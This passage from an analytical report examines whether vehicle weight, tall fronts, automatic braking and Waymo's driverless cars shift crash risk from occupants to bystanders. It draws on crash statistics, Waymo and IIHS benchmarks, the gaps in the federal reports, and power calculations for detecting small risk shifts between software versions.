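They also looked for changes in weight that had little to do with who was driving. When a manufacturer redesigns a model, the weight changes but the customers mostly stay the same. Between versions of the same model, each additional 1,000 pounds raised the risk to people in the other vehicle by 58%. Passengers also add weight, about 164 pounds each with clothes and belongings, and 1,000 pounds of passengers raised that risk by 46%. The passenger comparison is not conclusive, because people may drive differently with passengers on board, but it uses a different source of weight and gives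 nearly the same answer.

Differences between drivers did distort the estimate of how well a vehicle's weight protects its own occupants. Without adjustment for the driver, an extra 1,000 pounds seemed to lower their risk by only 0.05 points, half the adjusted figure. Older people tend to drive heavier cars and are more likely to die in a crash, which made heavier cars look less protective. The estimate of harm to the other vehicle hardly changed with the adjustment, because a car's weight has little to do with the age of the driver it hits. An auditor might likewise find bystanders' risk easier to estimate than users', since only the users choose the vehicle.

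These figures are per collision, so they leave out any effect of weight on how often vehicles collide. Anderson and Auffhammer cite a 1984 study by Evans in which 4,000-pound cars crashed 39% more often than 2,000-pound cars, after allowing for the driver's age. Heavy cars take longer to stop, but careless drivers may also prefer them. The increase in harm to bystanders per mile, which a rate ratio would measure, is therefore probably higher than 47%, but it is unclear how much higher.

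### Light trucks and tall fronts

White (2002), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, had already tried to count deaths among both the occupants of heavier vehicles and the people they hit. The study used a national sample of police reports from 1995 to 1999, including about 136,000 two-vehicle crashes involving a car and 14,000 crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist. To separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the driver, it adjusted for speeding, negligent driving, age and seat belts, among other things, but it had no check like the one based on collisions between vehicles of equal weight.

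White estimated that replacing every American pickup and van with a car would prevent 3,695 fatal crashes a year for other people and cause 1,435 more for the former pickup and van occupants, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. For SUVs the ratio was 0.44 to 1, but White's sample had only 16 two-vehicle crashes in which an SUV occupant died. The published article, White (2004), gives a ratio of at least 4.3 to 1 for large vehicles. It also estimates that replacing a million cars with light trucks causes between 34 and 93 more deaths a year among people outside the trucks.

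The estimates for pedestrians vary even more. White's 2002 figures imply that replacing all SUVs, pickups and vans with cars would prevent about 2,800 fatal crashes a year involving pedestrians or cyclists, nearly half of all such deaths at the time. In a later comparison of American cities, the economist Justin Tyndall estimated that this replacement would have prevented 460 pedestrian deaths in 2019, when these vehicles were far more common. Both studies find that large vehicles are more dangerous for pedestrians, but a regulator could not use them to reliably estimate the number of deaths.

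Weight is probably not the main reason. In an idealised collision at 45 mph, increasing a vehicle's weight from 2,000 kg to 3,000 kg raises the speed at which it throws a 70 kg person from 87 to 88 mph. *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) gives this example but examines the height of the front end. A tall front, like a bull bar, hits people higher on the body, and is more likely to push a pedestrian under the vehicle than onto the bonnet.

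Tyndall combined national crash data for 2016–2021 with Canadian records of vehicle dimensions. The final sample contained 3,375 crashes between one vehicle and one pedestrian, in which 308 pedestrians died. Each extra 10 cm of height raised the risk of death by 22% (confidence interval about 11% to 34%), and by 81% for children. When Tyndall included height, weight and body type in the same analysis, only height remained statistically significant.

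Men were driving 89% of the pickups that hit pedestrians, compared with 69% of all the vehicles that did, so Tyndall adjusted for the driver's sex and age and for the vehicle's speed. Going from 30 to 40 mph more than doubled the risk of death. But police had estimated speed in fewer than a third of the original 13,783 crashes, and they seem to have kept fuller records when someone died, since pedestrians died in 9.1% of the final sample and 6.7% of the original one. The analysis also has no equivalent of the equal-weight test, so aggressive drivers of tall vehicles could account for some of the 22%. It covers only the risk to pedestrians, and a researcher who wanted to show a risk shift would also have to show that the tall front makes the vehicle's occupants safer.

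### Automatic braking and the driver behind

Carmakers first sold many automatic braking systems as optional extras, so researchers could compare cars of the same model with and without them. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, did this for IIHS using police-reported crashes in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. Low-speed braking was standard on certain Volvos, so Cicchino compared those cars with similar luxury cars. She measured exposure in insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year) and adjusted for other factors that affect crash risk.

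| System | Hitting the vehicle in front | Hitting it and injuring people in other vehicles | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −18% | −13% |
| Automatic braking at low speed only | −43% | −44% | −12% |
| Warning and automatic braking at higher speeds | −50% | −59% | +20% |

The increase of 20% suggests that the most effective system made things worse for people in the car behind. Suppose a group of cars without the system hits the vehicle in front 100 times and gets hit from behind 100 times. With the system, the numbers would be 50 and 120, so total rear-end crashes would fall by 15%. Bystanders as a whole could still be better off, because people in the vehicle in front would be hit half as often. Cicchino's finding is therefore closer to Koopman and Widen's statistical risk transfer, in which net harm falls but one group fares worse, than to a shift from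 users to bystanders. A crash from behind can also injure the users.

The likely mechanism is that a car that brakes late and hard leaves the driver behind too little time to stop. For example, two cars are travelling 15 metres apart at 14 metres per second (about 31 mph), and the following driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the first car also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 12 metres. The second car needs 33 metres to stop but has only 27, so it hits the first. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 24.5 metres, and the second car stops about 6 metres behind it. Uber's engineers faced a version of this problem when they delayed emergency braking to avoid needless hard stops.

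However, automatic braking should be compared with what the car would have done without it. If the car would have hit the vehicle in front, it would have stopped even more suddenly, and the driver behind would have been no safer. Automatic braking adds risk for the driver behind mainly when the alarm is false, or when the car's own driver would have steered away or braked more gently.

Some of the 20% increase could also come from how researchers classify crashes. In a three-car pile-up, the middle car may hit the one in front and then be hit from behind. In IIHS's later study of General Motors cars, that middle car is classified as having hit another vehicle, because its first impact was at the front. If automatic braking stops it in time but the third car still runs into it, it is classified as having been hit from behind. If the 2017 study used the same rule, part of the increase would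 be reclassified crashes, with no added harm to the driver behind. A count of injured people in each vehicle would help settle this, but the 20% figure is based on crash counts.

Other studies confirmed the benefit but did not test the 20% figure. *Effectiveness of Low Speed Autonomous Emergency Braking in Real-World Rear-End Crashes* (Fildes et al., 2015) pooled data from several countries and found 38% fewer rear-end crashes. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) found that General Motors cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 43% less often, after adjusting for drivers, locations and other equipment. The unadjusted difference was 51%. The study gives no figure for how often these cars were hit from behind.

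It might not have settled the question anyway. The cars with automatic braking hit another vehicle only 236 times, and the confidence interval for the rate ratio ran from 0.43 to 0.78, about a third either side of the estimate of 0.57. If these cars were hit from behind about as often as they hit others, a 20% increase in rear impacts would have been well within the margin of error.

An earlier IIHS analysis deliberately excluded such crashes. *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) explains that the feature "wouldn't be expected to prevent them". That is a good reason to exclude them from an estimate of the feature's benefit, but the feature could still cause such crashes.

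### Induced exposure

Researchers who don't know how far each group of cars has driven often use a method called induced exposure. They choose a type of crash that the feature should not affect and use the number of such crashes as a stand-in for miles driven. For automatic braking, a common choice is being hit from behind, on the reasoning that this is mostly the other driver's doing and happens more often to cars that spend more time in traffic. The estimated effect is

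(front hits ÷ rear hits, with the feature) ÷ (front hits ÷ rear hits, without it)

where a front hit means running into the vehicle in front and a rear hit means being hit from behind. The method needs only crash records, and it partly corrects for where people drive, since a car that spends its life in heavy traffic will have more crashes of both kinds.

The main assumption is that the feature leaves the comparison crashes unchanged. If the 2017 results are right, that assumption fails for automatic braking. With the numbers from the earlier example, the calculation is (50 ÷ 120) ÷ (100 ÷ 100), or 0.42. A researcher would report that the system prevents 58% of front hits, when the true figure is 50%, because the 20 extra crashes from behind would look like extra driving. The harm to the people behind would make the system look better. S has the same weakness, because the miles cancel there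 too.

*Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (Cicchino, 2023) studied pickups using both induced exposure and crashes per registered vehicle. *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash rates for pickups, but few are equipped* (IIHS, 2022) reports that, per registered vehicle, pickups with automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 43% less often. An auditor can look for the hidden harm by using both methods on the same vehicles. Dividing the ratio from registrations by the ratio from induced exposure gives the change in how often those vehicles are hit from behind, which in the example is 0.50 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.2.

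The problem is worse for a control policy, because it acts for the whole journey. Automatic braking acts for only a few seconds at a time, so a researcher might find a comparison crash that it barely affects, such as being hit from the side by someone running a red light. With a control policy, even that crash may depend on how quickly the car sets off when its light turns green. An auditor would do better to get the actual mileage than to rely on a comparison crash.

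### Why the effect of weight was detectable

The effect of weight was very large, at 47%. The estimate drew on 2.8 million crashed vehicles, and someone died in about 6,500 of them, yet its confidence interval still extended about 5 percentage points either way. With the same data, an effect of 5% would have been barely distinguishable from zero.

Anderson and Auffhammer could still estimate the effect of small weight differences, because the vehicles in their data ranged from 1,500 to 6,000 pounds and the risk to others rose roughly in a straight line with weight. An extra 100 pounds should raise that risk by about 5%. They could never have found this by comparing two models that differed by 100 pounds. Two versions of a car's software don't provide a similar range of differences, unless the developer can exaggerate the suspected difference in a simulator or on a test track.

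Researchers could also tell which equipment had been in each crash. A car's weight and shape hardly change during its life and can be checked years later. For *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024) measured the fronts of 2,958 kinds of vehicle from photographs and matched them to 17,897 crashes. Researchers can look up a car's weight from its identification number, but not the software version it was running on the day of a crash, which may have been in use for only a few weeks.

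Finally, the police reports recorded deaths separately for each vehicle, so Anderson and Auffhammer could use the same collisions to estimate both the protection for a car's own occupants and the danger to everyone else. NHTSA's tables for Tesla don't separate the two groups, so they couldn't be used to make both estimates.

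## Waymo's crash record, read for people inside and outside the car

Waymo publishes enough crash data for an auditor to partly separate harm to users from harm to bystanders. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 182 instead of 1,023. That total could hide a shift of risk from users to bystanders because it combines people inside and outside the car, so Waymo's breakdowns by crash type and airbag deployment are more useful.

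### The human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required of companies with automated vehicles since 2021. To calculate the human crash rate, its researchers start with police-reported crashes in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and divide by the miles people drove on the remaining roads.

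The human benchmarks count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The per-driver rate is the right one to compare with Waymo's, because Waymo's mileage excludes the cars its vehicles collide with. Using the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make Waymo look twice as dangerous as an equally good human driver.

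Waymo next adjusts the benchmark to match where its cars drive. Taxi riders mostly travel in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often, so Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights each cell's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. In data through July 2024, this raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, according to the release notes (Waymo, 2025).

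Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark to include crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so correcting for this means multiplying the reported number by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

The matching is incomplete. The human mileage is an annual average, so the benchmark cannot account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The national estimate of unreported crashes may also be wrong for a particular city. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police data leave out vehicles that nothing touched. If a Waymo stops abruptly and the car behind it stops in time but is hit by a third car, Waymo's figures leave out the people hurt.

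Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for IIHS, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of every crash in the federal reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, instead of correcting for unreported crashes. Their human benchmark is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, much lower than the 3.77 in Waymo's own comparison, partly because they used whole urban areas and did not weight them by where Waymo drives. Their injury crash rate for Waymo is also lower, at 0.28 per million miles instead of 0.67. The resulting reduction is 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, so the result does not seem to depend on Waymo's method.

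### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

In a crash between a car and a pedestrian or cyclist, the injured person is nearly always outside the car, so the number of these crashes is the closest thing in Waymo's data to a direct count of harm to bystanders.

The table gives an exact 95% Poisson interval for each of Waymo's counts. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. For a count of 7, the lower limit is the average at which 7 or more crashes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the average at which 7 or fewer would. The last column removes both upward adjustments from the benchmark, dividing it by 1.47 for unreported crashes and by 1.29 for location. This is a rough test, since the 29% location adjustment applied to all injury crashes in an earlier period.

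| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Benchmark without the adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 | 93 | 49 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 65 | 34 |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 | 43 | 23 |

Even at the upper limits, Waymo's cars had at least 84% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark and at least 74% fewer with cyclists. For chance and a bad benchmark to hide an increase for pedestrians, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high. Compared with human driving, then, Waymo has not shifted risk onto pedestrians or cyclists as a whole. (Teoh and colleagues' own estimate for cyclists is much less certain, as it rests on three crashes.)

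The age of the cars doesn't explain much of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Swiss Re, an insurer that worked with Waymo, found that over 25 million driverless miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. But these claims depend on who was responsible, so they are weaker evidence about crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo.

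Waymo's totals still combine every version of the software, so they cannot show the effect of an update. Waymo explains that dividing up the miles would reduce statistical power. Waymo (2026) emphasised how consistent its safety had been when it announced its figures through March 2026. But more than 220 million of the 271.3 million miles in the June figures were also in the March figures, so a change in safety would show up slowly in the totals.

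An outsider can isolate recent months by subtracting an earlier release of Waymo's figures from the latest one. Through December 2025, the cars had 5 injury crashes with pedestrians against a human benchmark of 66, and 7 with cyclists against 46. Subtracting these leaves 2 of each in the first half of 2026, against about 27 and 19 expected of human drivers. The cars still did far better than people after Waymo had made them more assertive. But two crashes of each type are far too few to rule out even a doubling of the cars' own earlier rate, which would be a large shift for an update.

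### Airbags inside and outside the car

For crashes between vehicles, airbag deployments are a better guide than injuries to who was in danger, because each deployment belongs to a known vehicle and a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. But deployments are only a proxy for harm, and they leave out pedestrians and cyclists.

Waymo reports the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle and the rate of crashes in which one deployed in the Waymo. Subtracting the second from the first gives the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed only in other vehicles.

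| Crashes per million miles with an airbag deployed | Human benchmark | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| In the Waymo, or the human driver's own car | 1.06 | 0.05 | −95% |
| Only in another vehicle, by subtraction | 0.55 | 0.24 | −56% |

The user rate ratio is about 0.05 and the bystander rate ratio is about 0.44. Both are below 1, so both groups benefit, though unequally, and risk has not shifted onto bystanders. Yet S is about 2.2, more than twice its value for an extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight, which does endanger other people. An auditor who ranked the two cases by S alone would wrongly put Waymo first.

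Rounding makes little difference to the 56%, which could be anywhere from about 54% to 59%. Including Atlanta makes a bigger difference. Waymo gives no figure there for airbags in its own cars, and the overall benchmark of 1.06 appears to include Atlanta's miles but not its airbag deployments. If so, the subtraction would wrongly assign all of Atlanta's human airbag crashes to the "only in another vehicle" row. It is safer to leave Atlanta out, so the counts below use the rates and mileage for the other four cities.

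| City | Inside: Waymo | Inside: human benchmark | Outside only: Waymo | Outside only: human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 7 | 85 | 21 | 37 |
| San Francisco | 5 | 93 | 21 | 66 |
| Los Angeles | 0 | 67 | 19 | 15 |
| Austin | 1 | 41 | 4 | 8 |
| All four | 13 | 286 | 65 | 126 |

Without Atlanta, the benefit is still unequal between people inside and outside the car. The reduction outside the car is 48%, with an exact Poisson interval of about 34% to 60% based on the 65 crashes.

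In Los Angeles, by contrast, airbag deployments inside the car fell from an expected 67 to none, while those only outside it rose from an expected value of about 15 to 19. That increase is well within chance, since the interval for 19 crashes runs from 11 to 30, and the measure is also flawed, so the apparent shift of risk to people outside the car may not be real.

The subtraction removes every crash in which airbags went off in both vehicles, even though those crashes also endangered people in the other vehicle. Human drivers have many such crashes and Waymo has few, so the benchmark for bystanders comes out too low. We can get a better one from symmetry. When two human drivers collide, each is the other's crash partner, so over many collisions airbags deploy in the partner's car about as often as in the driver's own. Single-vehicle crashes have no partner, and they account for about 54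 of the 286 human crashes in which an airbag deployed in the driver's own car. Subtracting them gives an estimate of roughly 230 crashes in which an airbag deployed in the other vehicle.

Waymo's comparable figure is between 65 and 78 crashes, depending on how many of the 13 crashes that deployed an airbag in the Waymo also deployed one in another vehicle. This puts the reduction for people in other vehicles at around 70%, higher than the subtraction suggested. In Los Angeles, the same method gives a benchmark of more than 50 crashes, compared with Waymo's 19, and the apparent shift in risk disappears. The estimate is rough because some of the other vehicles are lorries or motorcycles and some crashes involve three vehicles.

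### Why people outside gain less

Part of the difference between people inside and outside the car comes from single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a wall or a tree, which mostly endanger the people in the car. Human drivers would have had about 54 single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo had none.

Most of the rest seems to come from rear-end crashes, which account for 34 of Waymo's roughly 80 airbag crashes, compared with 57 of about 436 in the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, in two-vehicle crashes serious enough to report to the police. But people still run into the back of Waymos, and front airbags are designed for frontal impacts, so the airbag that goes off is usually in the car behind.

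Waymo doesn't publish how many of the 34 happened this way. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into other vehicles 12 times for every 100 times other vehicles ran into them, a ratio of 0.12. For human drivers, the ratio is 1 because every such crash has one vehicle in each role.

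If Jang's ratio holds for airbag crashes, the Waymo was hit from behind in about 30 of the 34. The benchmark of 57 counts both vehicles in each human crash, so only half, or about 28, are cars hit from behind. On this estimate, Waymos are hit from behind hard enough to set off an airbag about as often as human-driven cars are. With so few crashes, the true rate for Waymos could plausibly be anywhere from 30% lower to 50% higher. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were hit 40% less often across all police-reportable rear-end crashes, but the confidence interval for that figure also just includes no difference.

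People in other vehicles are therefore safer overall, but it is unclear whether those driving behind a Waymo are. A shift of risk is harder to rule out for them than for any other bystanders, and automatic braking may also have put following drivers at risk.

Jang looked for signs that abrupt braking was causing these crashes and found none. Driverless cars were stationary at the moment of impact in 52% of the rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. In several other types of crash, they were stationary far more often than human-driven cars. Jang's finding is only slightly reassuring, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so a lower share of stationary cars is compatible with more hard braking. An auditor would need the cars' speed records from the seconds before each crash to check for hard braking.

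### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but a robotaxi often travels empty to collect a rider or to recharge. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 police-reportable crashes in their study (48%) involved an empty Waymo. In Jang's wider sample, which includes other companies, the robotaxi was empty in 52% of driverless crashes.

Empty trips can make users look safer without any change in how the car drives. Suppose a fleet drives exactly as people do, but half its crashes happen when the cars are empty. Users' injuries per mile will be about half the human rate and bystanders' will equal the human rate, so S will be 0.69. If the software then becomes 5% more dangerous to bystanders, the rate ratios will be 0.5 and 1.05. An auditor would report a risk shift, although users are no safer on any trip they take.

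Jang estimated how much empty cars affect the injury figures. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars in the comparison, but in 28% of the 167 driverless crashes. Among the 80 driverless crashes with someone in the car, the share was 44%. Leaving out the empty cars narrowed the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so they accounted for about 42% of it. However, this adjustment creates another problem, because trips with a rider may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

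These percentages describe how often a crash injures someone once it has happened, so they can't be used to lower Waymo's 82% by a fixed amount. That would require knowing how many miles the cars drove empty, and neither Waymo nor the official statistics on human driving break down mileage by whether the car carried passengers. Waymo argues that empty cars cannot explain most of its benefit, because its reduction in airbag crashes, which doesn't depend on occupancy, is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes, and because an empty car can still injure people outside it. Both points are sound, but they concern the total benefit. The airbag figures are safer to use than the injury figures for comparing the benefit to users with the benefit to bystanders.

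Collisions involving empty Waymos could also help an auditor, because anyone hurt in one must be a bystander. Of the 87 crashes involving empty driverless cars in Jang's data, 12 (14%) injured someone. A regulator who knew how many miles the cars drove empty could calculate a rate of harm to bystanders without working out who was injured in each crash.

### What the federal reports leave out

In most other crashes, the federal reports don't show who was hurt. The reporting form has one field for the worst injury in the crash, which NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* calls "Highest Injury Severity Alleged". The entry looks the same whether a lorry runs into a robotaxi and a rider breaks an arm, or the robotaxi breaks a cyclist's arm. The entry also doesn't give the number of people injured.

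Waymo uses the worst injury to anyone in the crash, with good reason, since counting only injuries inside its cars would leave out the people hurt outside them. But this measure combines both groups into a single rate, and an auditor needs a separate rate for each to find a shift of risk. Matching each crash to a police report might show whether the injured people were inside or outside the Waymo car, and Waymo already requests police reports for crashes with serious injuries.

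In April 2025, NHTSA issued a third version of the order, which took effect on 16 June and removed some detail from the form. According to Waymo's release notes, the earlier form had separate fields for airbag deployments in the automated vehicle and in its crash partner, and the new one has a single field for any airbag. Waymo says this does not affect its count of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle. But outsiders can no longer use that field for the inside-and-outside calculation, which now depends on Waymo continuing to publish the rate for its own cars.

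The new version also treats minor crashes differently depending on who hit whom. A company must report any crash that causes more than $1,000 of damage. If no one is hurt and the damage is below that, it generally has to report the crash only if its vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Minor crashes in which someone runs into a robotaxi are therefore mostly missing from the data. No human data follow the same rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of property damage with a human benchmark. The rule doesn't affect more serious crashes, but the minor ones might have given an early warning of risk to drivers behind the robotaxis.

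Towing is another misleading sign of which vehicle was damaged more. In the federal reports on 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026, Jang found 791 in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. These counts don't show that the automated vehicles took most of the damage, because operators tow a car whenever it cannot continue driving itself, even if the only damage is to a sensor.

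When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34. An auditor who used towing to measure harm would overstate the damage to the users' side and could miss a shift onto bystanders.

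The reports also include the operator's written account of each crash. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify these accounts, with instructions to determine which vehicle struck the other from the points of contact and to ignore fault. In 26 crashes, the contact areas recorded on the form showed that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle. The model classified only 7 of these (27%) the same way. Using the accounts instead of the contact areas would have lowered the share of crashes in which the automated vehicle struck another from 10.7% to 4.1%.

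Jang's explanation is that the model followed the operators' framing. The ratio of 0.12 for rear-end crashes avoids this problem because it comes from the contact areas. Teoh and colleagues' counts are more vulnerable because the researchers identified the striking vehicle from the written accounts. All three are experienced crash researchers, and at least two had to agree on each crash, but nobody has measured whether human readers are misled in the same way.

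The accounts also leave things out. The model had to judge whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police, and any airbag deployment met that threshold. It labelled 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable, each time because the account did not mention the airbag. An auditor should therefore rely on the coded fields wherever they exist and use the written accounts only to fill gaps.

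### Operators that publish no mileage

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and Teoh and colleagues could not find enough mileage data from any other operator to calculate a crash rate. They counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 64 involving Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from those counts which company's cars were more dangerous.

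Some researchers estimate the missing miles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) extrapolates from Waymo's total of about 170 million miles by December 2025 to the whole industry. One source implied that Waymo accounted for 49% of industry miles and another suggested 68%, so the paper used the average, which gave about 300 million. The 49% share would have given 347 million and the 68% share 250 million, a difference of almost 40%. The estimate may be good enough to show that the industry's crash rate is falling quickly, but it is too imprecise to detect a shift of a few per cent in one company's software.

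Jang's approach avoids the problem by comparing only the mix of crashes. For example, Jang found that the share of crashes involving a single vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The method can include every operator that files reports, but it cannot show whether any type of crash has become more or less frequent. The share of a company's crashes that involve cyclists could rise because its cars hit more cyclists or because they had fewer crashes of other kinds.

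S does not require mileage either, but it requires separate injury counts for users and bystanders, which the order's single injury field does not provide. The public federal data are therefore not enough to calculate the two rate ratios or S for any operator except Waymo.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless miles separate from supervised ones. They also want the injury field to use the same scale as police reports. An auditor looking for a risk shift would also need to know whether each injured person was inside or outside the automated vehicle, how many miles the cars drove empty, and which software version they were running.

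## The estimate for cyclists: how many crashes it takes to see a small shift

In the IIHS study of Waymo's driverless cars, Teoh and colleagues found that the cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, a rate ratio of 0.32 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with cyclists, the rate ratio was 1.19, which looks like a shift of risk onto bystanders, but that estimate comes from three crashes and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

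### Three crashes with cyclists

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents because companies often file several reports on one crash. They removed 239 incidents that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving, and two more that lacked a usable description. Of the remaining 736, they rated 80 as serious enough for a police report and another 79 as "maybe". A driverless Waymo was involved in 64 of these 159 crashes. For human drivers, they took about 900,000 crash involvements from police databases in Arizona, California and Texas, and 222 billion miles from federal traffic statistics.

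Human drivers hit or were hit by cyclists 11,198 times in those 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 2.5 such crashes, and Waymo had three. The confidence interval comes from

ln(1.19) ± 1.96 × √(1/3 + 1/11,198)

The human count adds almost nothing to the uncertainty, because 1/11,198 is tiny next to 1/3. With one fewer Waymo crash, the rate ratio would have been 0.79, and with one more it would have been 1.59. The data are consistent with Waymo having anywhere from 62% fewer crashes with cyclists than human drivers to nearly four times as many. A fleet exactly as dangerous to cyclists as human drivers would have three or more crashes over this distance 46% of the time.

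Even Waymo's count of three crashes with cyclists is uncertain. Across all companies, five such crashes passed the researchers' test, four of them rated "maybe". At least two of Waymo's three were therefore doubtful, and without them the rate ratio would be 0.40 or less. When Jang applied a similar test to the federal reports, 26.8% of crashes passed, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. A disagreement of that size hardly matters for a total of 64 crashes, but it could easily add or remove one cyclist crash, a third of Waymo's count.

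The researchers also judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in three of the five cyclist crashes, compared with 23 of all 159 crashes. This difference is arguably a better reason for concern than the rate ratio, although it too relies on five crashes and on accounts written by the operators. With so few crashes, an auditor would learn more by investigating each one than by calculating a rate.

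### Why Waymo's figure for cyclists is so different

Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show nine injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, a reduction of 86%. The longer mileage makes this estimate more precise, but it does not explain most of the gap between this estimate and the IIHS study's. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles, not many more than the IIHS study. It found 82% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, according to a summary by Human Progress.

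The two sources give roughly consistent crash rates for Waymo. Three crashes in 50 million miles is 0.060 per million, and nine in 271.3 million is 0.033. A fleet with the lower rate would still have three or more crashes in 50 million miles nearly a quarter of the time. The sources' benchmarks for human drivers disagree, with IIHS using 0.050 crashes with cyclists per million miles and Waymo using 0.240, almost five times as high.

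Waymo's adjustments for unreported crashes and for location would account for a factor of about 1.9. Geography probably explains part of the rest. Teoh and colleagues combined human crashes and miles from four urban areas, and the San Francisco area supplied 12% of those miles, compared with 32% of Waymo's. If drivers in San Francisco hit cyclists more often per mile than drivers in Phoenix or Los Angeles, the combined benchmark is too low for Waymo's fleet. IIHS's San Francisco area also includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself.

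The choice of benchmark changes the conclusion for cyclists but not for pedestrians. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 14 crashes with cyclists over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had nine, which would give a rate ratio of 0.66, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.25 that does not exclude equal risk. The same calculation for pedestrians gives 0.31, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.63, so Waymo is still clearly safer. The evidence that Waymo has not shifted risk onto cyclists therefore depends on Waymo's own benchmark being more accurate than the IIHS rate. That is likely, since its cars work in dense districts, but an independent city-by-city benchmark would make the case much stronger.

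### Crashes needed to compare two versions

Both comparisons concern human drivers. An auditor looking for a learned shift would often want to compare a new version of the software with the old one, and can calculate beforehand how many crashes the comparison would need.

Suppose both versions drive the same number of miles. If the old version averages *a* crashes, the new one averages *ra*, where *r* is the true ratio of the new crash rate to the old. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a variance of about 1/*a* + 1/(*ra*), or (1 + 1/*r*)/*a*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

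A result is conventionally significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true value of ln *r* were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the estimate below the threshold half the time. To reach the threshold in 80% of repetitions, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. This 80% is the statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. So

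ln *r* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((1 + 1/*r*)/*a*)

and rearranging gives

*a* = (1 + 1/*r*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *r*)²

For a 10% increase, *r* is 1.10 and *a* is about 1,650 crashes. Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, or one per 39 million, so each version would have to drive about 64 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, that distance would take about 300 years.

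| Increase in injury crashes with pedestrians | Crashes needed under the old version | Miles per version | Years per version at 4 million miles a week | Extra crashes under the new version by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39,600 | 1.5 trillion | 7,400 | 790 |
| 5% | 6,400 | 250 billion | 1,200 | 320 |
| 10% | 1,650 | 64 billion | 300 | 165 |
| 20% | 430 | 17 billion | 80 | 86 |
| 50% | 79 | 3.1 billion | 15 | 40 |
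| 100% | 24 | 0.95 billion | 5 | 24 |

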